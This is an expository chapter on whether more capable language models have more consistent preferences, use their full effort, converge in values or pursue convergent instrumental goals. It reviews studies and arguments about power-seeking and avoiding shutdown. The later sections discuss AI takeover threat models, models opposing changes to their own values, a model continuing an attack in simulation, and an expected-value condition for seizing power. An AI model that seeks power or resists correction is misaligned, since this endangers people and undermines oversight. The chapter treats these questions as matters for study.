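Suppose a more capable version replaces the bug-fixing model. The new version might have a different final goal, such as making software that people enjoy using rather than making tests pass. It might have the old goal but pursue it harder or more consistently across projects. It might also adopt new instrumental goals, such as getting access to more computers. The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so a change in consistency, effort or instrumental goals wouldn't count against it.

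### More consistent preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured how consistent 23 language models were in their preferences. They wrote a list of 500 outcomes, including receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked each model which of two it preferred. They presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

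One measure was how often three preferences formed a cycle, as with the drinker who kept paying to swap tea, coffee and juice. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, since two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. The more capable models had fewer cycles, and the largest had them in less than 1% of cases.

The team also tried to summarise each model's choices by giving every outcome $x$ an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for some randomness. The predicted chance that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

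$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For average values of 2 and 1 and variances of 0.5, the chance is $\Phi(1)$, or 84%. Values of this kind predicted the choices of capable models more accurately than those of weak ones.

The models' answers had no consequences for them, and people often say they prefer one thing and then choose another. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, or which of two professional tasks to start, and then carry out their choice. On the questions, more capable models were again more consistent, with a correlation of −0.67 between a model's ability and how often its preferences formed cycles.

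Part of this trend came from weak models that mostly picked options by position. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the second figure is too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a model that picks by position is inconsistent whatever the reason. That is true, but a model that stops doing this may just be processing the question more accurately.

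In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote six variations of each, three better and three worse. A nature reserve, for example, might protect more or fewer endangered species. They compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model that prefers a modest reserve to some unrelated outcome should also prefer an excellent reserve to that outcome. The table shows how often a model's preference never weakened as the outcome improved from the worst version to the best.

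| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less consistent than the middle one, and reasoning before answering helped more than size did. Most models recognised the better version when they compared two directly, so they weren't simply confused about the order.

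The test counts a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions as a failure, although most models' preferences did rise overall. But it also passes a model that always rejects the reserve, however good the reserve is. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, 80.1%, but showed a statistically reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons. A model can have a stable broad ranking and still be erratic about finer distinctions, so the results are compatible with fewer cycles among very different outcomes.

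### Steady errors and random ones

A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal should keep failing in the same way, whereas a confused system should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to ask what kind of failure to expect from more capable models. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

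$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance.

Suppose two models each fail 20% of a project's tests on average. One always fails the same tests, so all of its error is bias and its incoherence is 0. The other has a 20% chance of failing each test on every attempt. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result is 0.8, its squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Its incoherence is therefore 0.16/0.20, or 80%.

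Every model they tested was more incoherent on problems where it reasoned longer or took more actions. Those problems also tended to be harder, so the team compared attempts at the same problem. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others but considerably more incoherent. The effect of size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, whose models have up to 32 billion weights, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise with size, but this trend was noisy.

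A model's incoherence can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. If its chance of passing each test rises from 50% to 90%, its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Its squared bias falls further, from 0.25 to 0.01, so its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence is mostly wrong answers to science questions and failed code repairs, which are weak evidence about a system's goals, since a chess player who blunders at random may still be trying to win every game. The study also used tasks with clear right answers, and the researchers worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing. Some misconduct is consistent, as when Claude Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run of one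 simulation.

### How hard a model works

A model that consistently ranks one outcome above another may still do nothing to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured seven models' preferences using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

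Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better work, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without one. The sponsor did affect their work in some cases. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. If a goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, many of the preferences in these studies may not be goals.

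Everitt and colleagues' goal-directedness score measures how much of its ability a model uses, so they had to estimate how tall a tower each model could build using its full ability. They had the model estimate the heights of single blocks from noisy measurements and recorded its errors. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights of all the blocks and stacked the two that seemed tallest. If the model's real tower was shorter than the simulated one, the model had presumably measured less carefully than it could have.

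The eight models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score seems to reflect something stable about a model. But the score was not strongly related to ability. GPT-4o, for instance, could build a specified tower almost perfectly, yet did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. The method relies on models making their best effort on the small tasks, and it can't distinguish a lack of effort from a competing aim, such as a trained habit of keeping answers short.

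Wang and colleagues found that models' effort depends on the kind of work. They let models choose between a task and a version twice as long. More capable models were more likely to choose the short version of tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words, than of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. But more capable models did more when they had free time and a set of tools. Greater ability therefore doesn't seem to bring a general increase in effort.

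### Do capable models agree about right and wrong?

If intelligence led to particular values, more capable models should increasingly agree on them. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' values over 500 outcomes and found that those of capable models were more alike than those of weak ones, even across developers. Wang and colleagues found that their 20 models had similar preferences about which kinds of question to answer. All of them liked explaining concepts and avoided making ethical judgements. They agreed less about professional tasks, where models tended to resemble others of similar capability.

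*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) examined dilemmas about whom a driverless car should save. Larger models made better judgements by the study's measure and differed less from one another, even after controlling for model family. The improvement was slow, with an exponent of 0.10. If a model's distance from human judgements shrinks at that rate, a model ten times larger is only about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. The study also notes that larger models might be more predictable without converging on one set of values.

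Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. He used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into several foundations, to compare models' responses with those of a representative sample of people. The models relied on different foundations from one another and from people, and these differences grew with capability.

Both trends could be real, because people can agree about a case for different reasons. Two judges may both condemn a theft, one because it hurt the victim and the other because it broke the law. Conversely, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models reasoned about ethics in broadly similar ways but did not always give the same answers. It also warns that famous dilemmas may only prompt a model to repeat summaries it has learned, in which case agreement about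 them is weak evidence of shared values.

### Separating capability from training

The more capable models in these studies also tend to be newer, and developers train new models differently from old ones. If all developers had started rewarding models in 2025 for rejecting violence, later models would be both more capable and more peaceful, even if capability had no effect on values.

Models also learn from much of the same text, and as two models get better at predicting that text, they become more alike, just as students who share a textbook agree more as they learn it better, even about its errors. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared pretraining data explains much of the convergence they found. Moral insight is an unlikely explanation for some of the values they measured. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

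On this explanation, ability helps cause the agreement, but the data determine what the models agree on. If intelligence led to certain values by itself, perhaps because intelligent systems discover moral truths that motivate whoever knows them, models trained on very different data should also converge on those values.

Researchers could test this by training small and large models on two collections of text that teach the same skills but express different values, then giving all the models the same later training. Suppose the small models choose a selfish action in 30% of cases after one collection and in 60% after the other. If the large models do so in 20% and 70% of cases, greater ability has made them follow their data more closely. If the large models' figures are instead 10% and 12%, greater ability has led to similar values whichever collection they were trained on. Researchers would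 need to repeat the experiment with other collections to show that the result holds for more than one pair of values.

Existing studies cover parts of this experiment. Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in models' training data but kept model size the same. Comparisons within the Qwen3 or GPT-5.4 families vary size, but developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which passes on values as well as skills. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this practice may make the small models more consistent than the larger ones.

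Letting a model reason for longer is another way to raise its ability without giving it new data. In the GPT-5.4 family, longer reasoning made preferences more consistent at every model size, which is some of the best evidence that ability itself affects consistency. But it doesn't show that reasoning changed what the models preferred.

Researchers also need to compare models before and after the later stages of training. Wang and colleagues had no base models, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from pretraining. In Ajayi and colleagues' test, the base version of GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished version without reasoning. The gap suggests that later training made the model's preferences much more consistent. However, Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model by its probabilities instead of its answers, which may have made small dips more common.

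### Goals that help with almost anything

Even if ability doesn't determine a system's final goals, it may help predict its instrumental ones. The farm-planning program that counts wheat and the one that counts herons would make different choices about draining the marsh. But both could achieve more with extra land, more money and better weather forecasts, and neither can pursue its goal after being switched off. Replacing either program's goal with the other's would also lead to worse results by its original goal. Bostrom calls instrumental goals like these convergent, because achieving them would make success more likely for many final goals in many situations. A more capable planner is more likely to recognize that these goals are useful and pursue them.

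Mazeika and colleagues found a simple form of means-ends reasoning that was stronger in more capable models. They described 20 scenarios in which two starting situations had different chances of leading to a good or bad result. The values that larger models gave the starting situations matched those chances more closely. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the chances unrealistic.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to prove a general version of the claim. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He draws the agent's values for the outcomes at random, without favouring any outcome over another, to represent complete ignorance about its final goal. He assumes that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value by those values.

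Suppose one path lets such an agent choose between outcomes A and B, and another leads only to A. Half of all agents prefer B and take the first path. The others are indifferent between the paths, and if they toss a coin, half of them take the first path too. In total, 75% choose the path with more power.

Some kinds of power attract every agent that cares which outcome occurs. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can give any one of them a 60% chance, with the rest split equally between the other two. If extra money raised that chance to 80%, every agent with any preference among the outcomes would want the money.

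Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining one kind of power often means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. In a choice like the one in his proof, an agent faces ten equally likely outcomes and can either rule one out, which leaves the others with a chance of 1/9 each, or raise one outcome's chance to 1/4, which leaves the others with 1/12 each. An agent that fears a single disaster and is content with everything else should rule the disaster out, while an agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else should make that outcome more likely. Predicting the choice therefore requires some knowledge of the agent's goal.

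### Counting goals

Thorstad examines a theorem published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which supports the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In a simplified version, an agent that keeps running can choose among ten lasting outcomes, while being switched off leads to one other. If the agent's values for all eleven are random, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 10/11 chance, or about 91%, that it prefers to keep running.

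Thorstad replies by replacing the switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. It might count sheep in one state and count them differently in another. If Dreamland has 1,000 states, the same calculation gives a 99% probability (1,000/1,010) that the agent prefers to go there. If this is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sensible agent would regard Dreamland as much the same as being switched off, we can infer little from the number of states about what it will choose, and the original argument fails too.

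The deeper problem is that training doesn't draw goals at random. Thorstad gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two actions would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options wouldn't make a crime more likely. Tarsney accepts that real AI systems may have goals far from random, and he doesn't claim to have shown that they will seek power over people.

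Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that power could help an agent achieve its goals, the second is that the agent could pursue power, and the third is that it could pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Each claim needs more support than the one before, and he argues that the usual arguments don't establish the third. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

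### When seizing power would be worth the risk

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be attractive for most goals, unless an agent expected to do well without it or would have to give up too much to get it.

A simple calculation shows how ability and goals both enter. Let an agent give its best possible outcome a value of 1 and a failed attempt to seize power a value of 0. Suppose it expects $v$ if it makes no attempt, and $w$ if an attempt succeeds. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the agent gains by trying only when

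$$p\,w > v$$

An agent that wants to turn as much matter as possible into paperclips might expect only a thousandth of the best outcome from running a factory lawfully, so $v = 0.001$. With complete control it could reach nearly the best outcome, so $w$ is about 1, and even a 1% chance of success would make trying to seize control worthwhile. An agent that wants to run one library well might already expect $v = 0.95$ by lawful means, so it would need a better than 95% chance of success. If an agent also cares about other people, the harm it would do in seizing power lowers $w$, and if $w$ falls below $v$, even certain success would not make the attempt worthwhile.

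Greater ability can raise $p$, so an agent might seize power only once it is capable enough, even if its final goal hasn't changed. But ability can also raise $v$, since a more capable agent can achieve more by lawful means. The calculation supports Thorstad's point that convergence alone doesn't make a catastrophe likely. It also shows why an aim that always benefits from more resources is dangerous in a very capable system.

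The measurements by Mazeika and colleagues are also mixed. As the argument predicts, more capable models were more opposed to outcomes in which their own values would change. But they didn't favor peaceful forms of power more than less capable models did, and most were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. These are stated preferences, which Zhou and Ackerman found to be poor predictors of effort, so they can't show what a model would do given a real opportunity to take power.
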